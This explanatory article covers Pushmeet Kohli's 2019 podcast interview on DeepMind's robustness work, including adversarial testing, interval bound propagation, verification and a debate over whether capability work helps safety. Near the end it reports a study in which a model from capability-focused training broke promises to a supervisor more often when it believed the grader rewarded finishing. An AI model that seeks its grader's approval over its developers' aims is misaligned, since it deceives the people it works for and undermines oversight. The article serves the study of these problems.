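# Pushmeet Kohli's 2019 80,000 Hours interview on robust AI and succeeding in AI research

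## The interview and DeepMind's safety work in 2019

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who in 2019 led research on safe machine learning at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. On 3 June that year he was the guest on episode 58 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2019) published with a transcript as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. The conversation is about how the makers of a machine learning system can know that it will do what they meant, given that it learns its behaviour from data and nobody writes that behaviour down line by line.

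### The episode and its guest

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Robert Wiblin, its podcast host and then its director of research, says each episode is about one of the world's most pressing problems and how listeners could use their careers to solve it. Some listeners already knew a good deal of machine learning and wanted to know where to work, while others had only followed the news about DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo had beaten top players of the board game Go in 2016. Wiblin says in his introduction that he worries about whether AI systems will keep producing outcomes their designers are pleased with as the systems become more general and act with less supervision.

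Kohli and Wiblin discuss protein structure, ways of testing neural networks, how safety research relates to the rest of AI research, lessons from ordinary software, forecasting, and careers. The episode page also describes the kinds of jobs open at DeepMind and invites applications, so the episode was partly a recruiting notice, and Kohli was describing a company where he was a manager.

Kohli had come to DeepMind from Microsoft Research two years earlier, and by 2019 he ran two teams. The safe and robust AI team's job was to stress-test machine learning systems, find ways to make them behave as people expect, and prove mathematically that they do. Wiblin suggested that the statistical approach takes samples and finds that behaviour mostly falls within bounds, while the formal approach proves that it cannot fall outside them. Kohli replied, "Yes, absolutely." Quite a few of the interview's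 neatest formulations are likewise Wiblin's, with Kohli only agreeing.

The other team, AI for science, looked for scientific problems on which a large, dedicated group of machine learning researchers could make a difference. Kohli said that a problem a PhD student could solve with off-the-shelf methods might not be a good project for DeepMind. His main example was protein structure. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape often determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists could know the order of the molecules without knowing the shape, and Kohli said some had spent a whole PhD trying to find the structure of one protein.

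This second job has since grown. His current Google Research staff page, *Pushmeet Kohli*, lists him as Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and VP of Research at Google DeepMind, where he founded and leads the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit. The unit works on biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The first achievement listed is AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning model that predicts protein structure. The biography does not mention the safe and robust AI team.

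### Learning from examples

Kohli explained his safety work by describing a change in how people make software. Programmers used to specify how a machine should do a task, but with machine learning they specify what it should do, usually by showing it examples, and leave the machine to find a method.

A neural network, the kind of system he had in mind, is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable values called parameters (hundreds of millions, in some networks of 2019). Suppose engineers want one that names the object in a photograph. They collect many photographs and attach the right label to each. The network takes in the brightness values of the pixels, passes them through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and puts out a score for every possible label. At the start the parameters are random and the scores are worthless. A formula called the loss measures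 how far the scores are from the correct label, and the training program works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss falls a little. It does this over and over, across the whole collection. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ photographs, $y_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss. The $n$ pairs of photographs and labels contain all the information the engineers gave the network about the task, apart from their choices about its design and the training procedure.

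This is what Kohli meant when he called the examples a partial specification. A specification is a statement of what a system should do, against which someone can check its behaviour. If the examples are that 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9, whoever wrote them probably had squaring in mind, so 4 should give 16. But the formula $x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ also fits all three, because the added part is zero at 1, 2 and 3, and it turns 4 into 22. Infinitely many other formulas fit too, and the examples don't determine which one was intended. A network trained on photographs has the same problem, with far more ways to go wrong.

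Generalisation is how well a trained model behaves on cases it was not trained on. A model that had only memorised its examples would get all of them right and be useless on anything else. How a network handles new cases depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies its design and training give it to learn some of the formulas that fit the examples rather than others. Kohli said that none of this was new, since researchers have studied generalisation for as long as machine learning has existed. He thought the problem had become harder because the networks of 2019, unlike older models, were too complex to analyse. People were also starting to use these networks outside the laboratory, where mistakes have consequences.

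The usual check is to keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on them afterwards. A good score rules out plain memorisation, but it is an average over the sort of cases the engineers happened to collect. To illustrate what such a score can miss, Kohli described an image classifier with very high accuracy. If you perturb one of its images slightly, he said, it "will basically tell you that a school bus is an ostrich." Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong though a person would not.

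*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labelled a photograph a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. When the researchers added carefully calculated noise, the classifier labelled the result a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. No pixel had changed by more than 0.0078. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for a person to notice. Whoever makes such an image searches for the pattern of tiny changes that moves the classifier's scores most, so a test set of ordinary photographs would almost never contain one.

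Kohli also explained why asking a few test questions works tolerably well in a job interview but misleads people about a neural network. An interviewer can extrapolate from a few answers because humans think in roughly similar ways. Extrapolation is less reliable with a bird, and there is little basis for it with a neural network. Good answers on a thousand photographs are weak evidence that the network will handle another one correctly if somebody has tampered with it. This explains the interest in robustness, which means acceptable behaviour even on unusual or hostile inputs, not only on average.

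### How DeepMind divided up the problem

DeepMind's researchers had been trying for some time to classify the ways a system can fail besides adversarial examples. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small simulated worlds for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each world also had a performance function, hidden from the agent, that scored the behaviour the researchers wanted. If the reward and the hidden score differed, the problem was one of specification. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a door quickly may knock over a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't penalise it. If the two were the same and the agent still did badly, say because the world had changed since training, the problem was one of robustness. The researchers tested A2C and Rainbow, two well-regarded learning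 agents at the time, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

A third category came in September 2018, when DeepMind's safety researchers opened a blog with *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. Vika (2018) announced the blog in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, which includes a passage where the researchers name their three areas as "specification, robustness, and assurance" and say that later posts will broadly fit that framework.

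In their scheme, specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches what its operator truly wants, and it covers problems such as unwanted side effects. Robustness means staying within safe limits when something disturbs the system, such as an adversarial input or a setting unlike the training data. It includes both preventing failures and recovering from them. Assurance means understanding and controlling a system while it runs. This includes monitoring the system, which interpreting its internal workings helps with, and enforcing limits on it, for instance by making sure that people can interrupt it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also used these three headings in a series of introductory briefs.

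Kohli's own seven-member group, which called itself Robust and Verified Deep Learning, published its bugs post on 28 March 2019, about two months before the episode. The episode page lists the post under another title, *Towards Robust and Verified AI*. The post has a different list of three: testing whether a model is consistent with a specification, training models to be consistent with it, and formally proving that they are.

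Ortega, Maini and colleagues were sorting problems, while Kohli's group was listing techniques, so the two lists do not match item by item. All three techniques need a specification that has already been written. Testing searches for inputs on which the model violates it, training makes violations rarer, and proof shows that there are none within a stated set of inputs. The March 2019 programme therefore sits mostly inside the robustness area. It addresses specification only at the end, where Kohli and colleagues admit that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely and hope for systems that can learn specifications from partial human ones and from feedback. It barely covers assurance as the 2018 post defined it, since testing, training and proof are mostly done before a system goes into use.

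Under the 2018 definitions, formal verification falls under robustness, even though a proof sounds like a form of assurance. It is a way of preventing failures in advance, and it does not monitor or restrain a running system. An earlier research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also lists verification as the first of four areas of robustness research. It sums up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validity, another of the four, as "Did I build the right system?" The CSET overview defines assurance as human operators being able to easily analyse and understand a system, which is broad enough to include some verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a recent agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats verification as a separate stage of development, after specification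 and validation and after design.

"Specification" had two senses at DeepMind around 2019. Ortega, Maini and colleagues used it for a family of problems about capturing human intentions, while Kohli's group used it for a written property that a model either has or lacks. If the written property leaves something out, a network can provably satisfy it and still do something nobody wanted. How likely that is depends on the task. CSET's brief on specification gives an easy example, picking out the tiles of an online picture test that contain a traffic light, but notes that for many other tasks the designers' intentions are hard to express in precise mathematical language.

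### Two safety teams

DeepMind had a second safety group, the technical AGI safety team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. Kohli called the two groups "sister teams" that worked very closely and shared techniques. His team worked on problems that machine learning systems were already causing, while the AGI team worked on problems he described as extremely hard but "going to happen in a few years' time."

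In 2019 the AGI team was studying how to keep agents from causing side effects, how to work out what an agent has an incentive to do, and how to train agents on a reward learned from human judgements (reward modelling). This work seems closer to the specification area than to robustness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) assumes that a system can learn what its users intend to a sufficiently high accuracy, and equates this with learning to avoid specification problems, citing the post by Ortega and colleagues. Victoria Krakovna, who wrote about side effects, Tom Everitt, who wrote about incentives, and Jan Leike, who wrote about reward modelling, had all previously worked on the gridworlds. The comparable group today is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe as Google DeepMind's main group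 working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Wiblin introduced Rohin Shah on a later 80,000 Hours episode as the company's head of AGI alignment and safety.

Kohli played down the differences between the teams. When Wiblin asked whether near-term work would merge into long-term work as systems grew more powerful, he answered "One would hope so," and said that at a basic level the problems were quite similar. They were similar in the broad sense that both teams wanted systems to do what people intend, but it is less clear that progress on one agenda was progress on the other. A researcher could prove that small changes to a photograph cannot alter its label and still not know how to specify what a general-purpose agent ought to care about.

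Kohli conceded something close to this when Wiblin asked what was specific to the long-term problem. He said that a system that works in one narrow domain needs only a limited language for stating what it should do. But an AGI could in principle solve any problem on the planet, and he asked, "So then what is the language in which you specify it?" Wiblin suggested human language. Kohli replied that a very different intelligence might have its own concepts, so people would have to build a translator or build the system to share human concepts. His own team could mostly set this difficulty aside because it worked with specifications that a researcher can write as a mathematical relation between a network's inputs and outputs.

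## How Kohli's team tested, trained and verified neural networks

Once researchers have written down such a relation, they can search for an input that breaks it. A single such input shows that the network violates the specification. If the search finds none, either no such input exists or the search was too weak to find it, and much of the work of Kohli's group dealt with that ambiguity.

### Adversarial testing

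Kohli compared this kind of testing to the SAT and GRE, exams in which the next question can depend on the last answer. An examiner who chooses questions this way finds weak spots faster than one who writes ten questions in advance. Wiblin described a search that repeatedly takes the worst answer so far and asks harder questions of the same sort. Kohli accepted that as a simple version, but added that correct answers can be informative too. If a car gets from A to B without trouble, the way it drove may still help testers choose the next route.

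Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which Kohli co-wrote, gives the example of a company for which one car crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To be reasonably confident that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to test-drive it for at least that distance. In general, showing that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ random runs.

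Instead, they trained a second network, $f$, to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of a track. Evaluating $f$ takes almost no computation compared with running the agent. So the testing program draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The starting conditions come from the same distribution that random testing uses, so any failure the program finds could also have occurred in normal operation.

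Training $f$ requires examples of failure, but one of the agents in the study failed only about once in 110,000 runs, and its whole training had taken about 300,000 runs. The researchers therefore trained $f$ on records of earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed far more often. This assumes that the early versions and the final one fail in related ways. $f$ doesn't need to get the failure rate right, because the search only uses it to rank starting conditions.

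Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid body, which failed if it fell over. They tested five agents of each kind. For the median car, the guided search needed about 5 runs to find a failure, while random testing needed about 1,000. For the median humanoid, the guided search needed 33 runs and random testing needed 110,000. The median speed-up was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train $f$, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Random testing of the humanoid would have needed more runs than the whole of training to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

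Finding a failure doesn't tell anyone how often the agent fails. To estimate that, the researchers ran the agent more often on dangerous starts and then corrected for having done so:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how likely the start $x_i$ is in normal use, and $q(x_i)$ is how likely the testing program was to choose it. Estimating the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. For the car it took 750 instead of 11,000. A bad $f$ makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average, provided $f$ never rules out a start from which the agent can fail. However, the researchers conceded that with a limited number of runs, a noisy estimate will often be too low, making the agent look safer than it is. They also pointed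 out that the approach is insufficient if the final agent fails in ways its predecessors never did.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that, on average, navigated 3D mazes as well as people do, and searched for the maze layouts on which the agents did worst. The agents failed to reach the goal at all in some surprisingly simple mazes. Other agents, including some with significantly different architectures, failed in the same mazes. According to Kohli and colleagues, the failures persisted even after the researchers removed many of the walls. A tester picking hard-looking mazes by hand would probably have missed these mazes.

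None of this helps if the search is weak. Kohli and colleagues wrote that many image classifiers had looked robust against weak attacks but then scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. Even a fairly thorough search can miss a failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8. A standard attack, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, found no change to the image that fooled a small network. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network read the digit as a 2.

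### Interval bound propagation

To rule out every attack, researchers have to reason about all the permitted inputs together. Kohli described this as "asking the neural network infinite number of questions at the same time." He said that checking them one by one would use up all the computation in the universe, even for a network that reads handwritten digits. His solution was to describe the whole set compactly. As an example, he said the room he and Wiblin were sitting in contained infinitely many points, but six planes (four walls, a floor and a ceiling) bounded all of them. When Wiblin asked whether this meant shrinking the space to fewer dimensions, Kohli said the dimensions stay the same and only the description is short.

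People who verify ordinary software call this abstract interpretation. The analyst follows a simple description of a set of values through a program, rather than a single value, and works out what each operation does to the set. Kohli thought neural networks were easier to analyze this way than ordinary programs because they consist of a few kinds of simple operation.

Interval bound propagation is about the simplest version. The description is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for every number in a layer. Write the centre of the box as $c$ and its radius, half the width in each direction, as $r$. A layer of a typical network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. The new centre and radius are

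$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. The signs don't matter for the radius, because an uncertain input widens the range of the result whether its weight is positive or negative. Most layers then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range.

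Take a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, each uncertain by 0.1. It computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.7$$

and the specification is that $y$ must be positive. Both $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have centre 1 and radius 0.2, so both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU changes nothing because these are positive. The centre of $y$ is then $1 + 1 - 1.7 = 0.3$ and its radius is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The method therefore bounds $y$ between $-0.1$ and $0.7$, and it has not shown that $y$ is positive.

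In fact $y$ is always positive. When both sums are above zero, $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$, so $y = 2x_1 - 1.7$, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The method's lower limit would require $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be at their smallest together, but $h_1$ is smallest when $x_2$ is $0.1$ and $h_2$ is smallest when $x_2$ is $-0.1$. The box has a separate range for each number, so it does not capture that both depend on the same $x_2$.

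Researchers call such a method sound but incomplete. It is sound because the computed range always contains the true one, so an all-positive computed range would have proved that the true range was all positive too. It is incomplete because it cannot prove some properties that are true.

Over many layers the slack adds up, and on a network trained in the ordinary way the final box can be too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues got round this by training the network so that its boxes stay tight. Their loss has two parts:

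$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{fit}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the usual loss on the unaltered image. The second is the same loss computed on the worst scores the box allows, with the correct label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. If the correct label still scores highest, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer. The researchers began with $\kappa = 1$ and a box of zero width, then gradually lowered $\kappa$ to one half and widened the box. The method did not work well without the gradual widening.

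Computing the boxes takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small digit-reading network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with the boxes, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 2 minutes for another method that also gave guarantees.

The table gives the error rates that Gowal and colleagues report. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of images, here shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The verified error counts every test image that the network gets wrong, plus those for which the verifier could not rule out a harmful change. The highest error rate an attacker could cause therefore lies between the error under attack and the verified error.

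| Images and largest change per pixel | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Interval training, unaltered images | Interval training, under attack | Interval training, verified | Earlier verified result they compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.65% | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 3.67% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 19.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 78.22% |
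| ImageNet (shrunk), 1/255 | 48.84% | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% | none |

The digit results are good, with error provably no higher than about 8% even when an attacker may change every pixel by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the guarantee covered about a third of the test images, but the network's error on unaltered photographs was three times that of an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the guarantee covered about 6% of images, which is better than guessing (0.1%) but of no practical use. The method also did worse than an older one on CIFAR-10 when the permitted change was only 2/255.

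Crude box bounds were almost as good as an exact solver on networks trained to suit them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the bounds alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, compared with 67.96% from the solver. Because this result depends on the training, the bounds do little for somebody who already has a network and wants to know whether it is safe.

### Verification by duality

That person needs a method that works on any trained network. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018), which Kohli also co-authored, turned proof into a search for the largest violation. It expresses the specification as a quantity that must never exceed zero, then looks for the largest value that quantity can take over all permitted inputs. If the maximum is below zero, the property holds. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, which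 means every known algorithm can take impossibly long on some networks. But an upper bound on the maximum is enough to prove the property if that bound is below zero.

To get a ceiling, they allow the numbers in each layer to break loose from the layer before and charge a price for every mismatch. In the small example, the violation is $-y = 1.7 - h_1 - h_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for the values that go into the two ReLUs, let each vary freely between 0.8 and 1.2, and charge a price $\lambda$:

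$$\max_{x,\,z}\;\; 1.7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \lambda\big(z_1 - (x_1 - x_2)\big) + \lambda\big(z_2 - (x_1 + x_2)\big)$$

In any real run of the network, both large brackets are zero, so $\lambda$ has no effect. The maximum covers every real run, so it can never be lower than the true largest violation. With $\lambda = 0$ it is 0.1, the same useless answer that the boxes gave. But the two terms in $x_2$ cancel, and for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 the maximum is $0.1 - 0.2\lambda$. This is negative when $\lambda$ is above 0.5, which proves that $y$ is positive. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $-0.1$, exactly the true value.

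The dual problem is to find the Lagrange multipliers that give the lowest upper bound. A real network has many multipliers, and a program adjusts them step by step to lower the bound. Each step takes little computation because the relaxed problem splits into a separate small calculation for each neuron. Every set of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the user can stop at any point and keep the best one so far.

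The ceiling also depends on the ranges assumed for the hidden values (0.8 to 1.2 in the example). Dvijotham and colleagues tighten these ranges by running the same procedure on each hidden neuron and feeding the results back in. Kohli and colleagues describe this geometrically as using cutting planes to slice pieces off the boxes, like an extra plane across a corner in the picture of the room. The method is still incomplete because on most networks some gap remains even with the best Lagrange multipliers.

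Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on small networks. For changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255, the proved upper bound on the error rate was close to the lower bound from the best attack, so the true rate must lie in a narrow range. They also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial guarantees on CIFAR-10, for a network whose quality they called "rather poor."

The researchers also studied properties less closely related to image robustness. One network predicted whether a GitHub project would reach 40 commits within 250 days, and they bounded how many times its prediction could flip if somebody altered its inputs by up to 3%. In another test, they bounded how much error an attacker could cause in the sum of two handwritten digits.

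### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers now compare verification programs in an annual contest that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 sets of problems and the programs that seven teams ran on them. A seventh contest followed in 2026.

The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, improves on plain boxes by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of a pair of fixed numbers. In the small example, this would preserve the cancellation of $x_2$. It also splits hard problems into pieces. If the range of $x_2$ is cut into four equal parts, interval bounds alone put $y$ at 0.05 or more in each part, which is a proof. Splitting can in principle settle any question about a ReLU network, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input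 values, and halving the range of each would make $2^{3072}$ boxes. Much of the speed of modern verifiers comes from choosing which splits to make.

The networks in the 2025 problems ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGGNet-16, an image classifier, and the properties to be proved for it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole picture. The organisers set these as problems, so a network's inclusion doesn't mean anyone proved the property. The evidence is firmer for two image classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team left out the images on which a basic version of its method already succeeded, because they were too easy. So proofs of robustness for some individual images are routine at that size, at least for networks trained with verification in mind.

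Many of the properties concern machinery:

- An aerospace company asked whether a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part always gives answers in an expected range, and whether the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change.
- For a network that plans power flows on an electricity grid, the question was whether its worst violation of the physical limits stays within a tolerance.
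- Other problems asked whether a network steering a small aircraft keeps it stable.

In problems like the last of these, the network may have only six inputs, and the property covers a whole region of operating conditions, whereas a robustness proof for a photograph covers only that photograph and images very similar to it.

Verifiers have bugs too, and a sound method guarantees nothing if its implementation is wrong. The organisers therefore deducted 150 points for an incorrect answer and gave 10 for a correct one. They also included problems in which every property is false and the counterexamples are hard to find. Any program that reports a proof of one of these properties probably has a bug.

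Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are much harder to verify. One set of 2025 problems uses two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images and get about 60% of unaltered images right. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. Two other sets also include image transformers, in networks that take only four or five numbers as input. The organisers would like to verify larger systems, and for a workshop in January 2026 VNN-COMP listed robots controlled by vision-language-action models among the reasons for this work.

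The 2025 problems closest to language involved two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, the other with medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They reword the sentence in several ways without changing its meaning, draw the smallest box that contains all the results, and use a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The researchers suggest using such a classifier to screen what people type before it reaches a larger model, whose replies would remain unverified.

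## Whether making AI safe is separate from making it work

Kohli told Wiblin that safety work is to an organisation's advantage, and that he did not see machine learning safety as a tax, though a lot of people do. The guarantee on the CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy on ordinary photographs, a loss that could naturally be called a tax.

### Kohli's case

Kohli asked Wiblin to imagine that the two of them were going to drive around the planet. On a one-kilometre trip, a driver without a seatbelt will almost certainly arrive. Over the whole distance, the driver who wears one is noticeably more likely to finish. If each kilometre carries a chance $p$ of an accident that ends the journey, the chance of completing $n$ kilometres is

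$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$, the chance of failure per kilometre, is one in 100,000 (an invented figure). A one-kilometre trip then succeeds 99.999% of the time, but a 40,000-kilometre trip succeeds only 67% of the time. If the seatbelt halves $p$, the long trip succeeds 82% of the time. Similarly, when a system runs millions of times with little supervision, a failure rate too low to show up in a demonstration can make it unusable. This is why Kohli called safety work "enablement".

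The bridge analogy came from Wiblin, who had heard it from someone whose name he had forgotten. He said that nobody hires one group to build a bridge and another to stop it falling down, because a bridge that falls down isn't a bridge. Kohli replied, "Yeah, absolutely."

The seatbelt and the bridge support different claims. A seatbelt is added to a car that already drives, so it illustrates only that safety is worth the effort of adding it. The bridge implies the stronger claim that without safety there is no working product. Kohli seems to have believed the stronger claim as well. He described machine learning as a "translation service" that takes in specifications and returns a system that is supposed to meet them. An unreliable system is then a failed translation, and anyone who asks whether a model generalises is already working on robustness.

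Shah made a similar point four years later in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that alignment work, or more broadly making sure a model does good things and not bad ones, had more or less become the bottleneck to releasing useful products. The companies had the capabilities, but it was unclear whether they could direct them.

When Wiblin asked whether people might want to delay some capabilities research, Kohli said it depended on the context. He thought anyone deploying a system where lives are at stake ought to understand its behaviour, but experiments and proofs of concept could go ahead without that understanding. His seatbelt argument assumes that the driver is the one who gets hurt. A company has less reason to pay for safety if its failures hurt other people instead, or if nobody notices them.

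### Whether ordinary AI work helps safety

Two months later Wiblin asked Paul Christiano, who was then working on technical AI safety at OpenAI, about Kohli's views (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). Bensinger (2019) reposted the relevant passage on the forum LessWrong as *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. Christiano had only skimmed the Kohli transcript, and he was responding to Wiblin's summary as much as to Kohli himself.

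He agreed that getting AI systems to do what people want is closely linked to making them more capable. But he thought some work mainly changes when things become possible, while other work changes the direction in which the technology develops. He counted only the second kind as alignment work. The average piece of AI work contributes almost nothing to it, practically by definition, because increasing all AI work equally just makes everything happen sooner. Suppose that, on present trends, researchers will solve seven of ten alignment problems before somebody builds a dangerously powerful system. If all research goes 20% faster, the system arrives sooner and they will still have solved only seven.

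Christiano therefore thought that people who care about the long term should choose their problems carefully. Companies will solve the problems that keep them from selling a product, so an extra person adds most by working on problems that will matter later but don't block sales now. He counted adversarial testing and verification, the work of Kohli's own team, among the good choices, because they might teach a system what would count as a catastrophic failure in a new situation, which ordinary training doesn't do.

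Somebody who can get only a general machine learning job has reason to take it on either view. If Kohli is right, the work itself contributes to safety, since making a commercial model generalise better is part of the problem Kohli's team works on. If Christiano is right, the work's long-term benefits and harms roughly cancel out, though someone who cares about robustness will make many small decisions that help. The main reasons to take the job would then be to learn and to move to alignment later.

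Christiano called that plan "basically right" when Wiblin proposed it. He said he would accept a world with twice as many AI researchers if half of them really cared about the long term, even though it would leave less time to work on alignment. He would have preferred that those people go straight into thinking about the long term. The weakness Wiblin saw in the plan is that people get stuck in a job and convince themselves it is useful. People who accept Kohli's view can convince themselves especially easily.

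The disagreement matters more to a person choosing between two job offers, one with "safety" in its title. Kohli gives little reason to prefer that job, while Christiano gives a strong one. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised several such jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, though an advertisement doesn't indicate how hard they are to get.

Christiano thought faster AI progress mattered little for alignment and would probably benefit people and animals over the next hundred years, but Bensinger wrote that he would treat faster progress across the board as bad news. Bensinger also suggested that everybody should give at least some weight to not destroying the world themselves. When Shah asked in the comments whether this was an argument against taking general AI jobs, Bensinger said it wasn't. Another commenter, John Maxwell, was closer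 to Kohli. He thought safety might depend on the details of particular algorithms, which would make it valuable to have people worried about it working at the cutting edge.

Kohli again answered "Yeah, absolutely" when Wiblin asked whether work that improves capabilities generally improves alignment too. There is now some direct evidence against this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what users and developers wanted or to score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both usually produce the same behavior, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

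To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a snapshot on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish. The measure is the difference between the two rates of promise-breaking:

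$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader rewards finishing}) - R(\text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap. The rates were 40% and 24% on an early snapshot, a gap of 16 percentage points, and 87% and 9% on a late one, a gap of 78. The researchers ran similar tests on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding problems, the grader's influence again tended to grow during training, while the influence of users and developers relative to other authorities changed little.

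This seems to count against Kohli's claim more than Christiano's "wash" does, because more capability training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the evidence comes from one training run, and the tests covered only coding. OpenAI also left out safety training, and a company that found its product breaking promises 87% of the time would have a strong commercial reason to fix it. The bridge argument works for failures like that, which customers notice. But wherever the grader is right, a model that seeks its approval can score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues expect the two to behave differently where oversight is absent or flawed, and in those cases a company gets little warning from the market.

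### Misunderstanding and indifference

Kohli mostly described getting AI to do what people want as a communication problem. To explain what a car is, he said, a person might mention four wheels. If the learner then calls a child's four-wheeled scooter a car, the teacher adds that a car is bigger and people sit inside it. This works because both people already share most of the concepts. Showing a machine inputs and outputs is, he said, "a very poor form of teaching", and even a system that handles language well might not connect the words to the right things.

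Christiano agreed that this is a hard problem but saw it as a capabilities problem. He thought knowing what a person wants is a small part of predicting what that person would do, and he expected AI systems to get better at it because they would not be much use otherwise. His long-term worry was about systems that understand quite well what a person wants but aren't trying to help them get it. He also thought imperfect communication could be good enough. He had once believed that an AI system needed to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term, but by 2019 he thought it might be enough for a system to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they could still correct its course.

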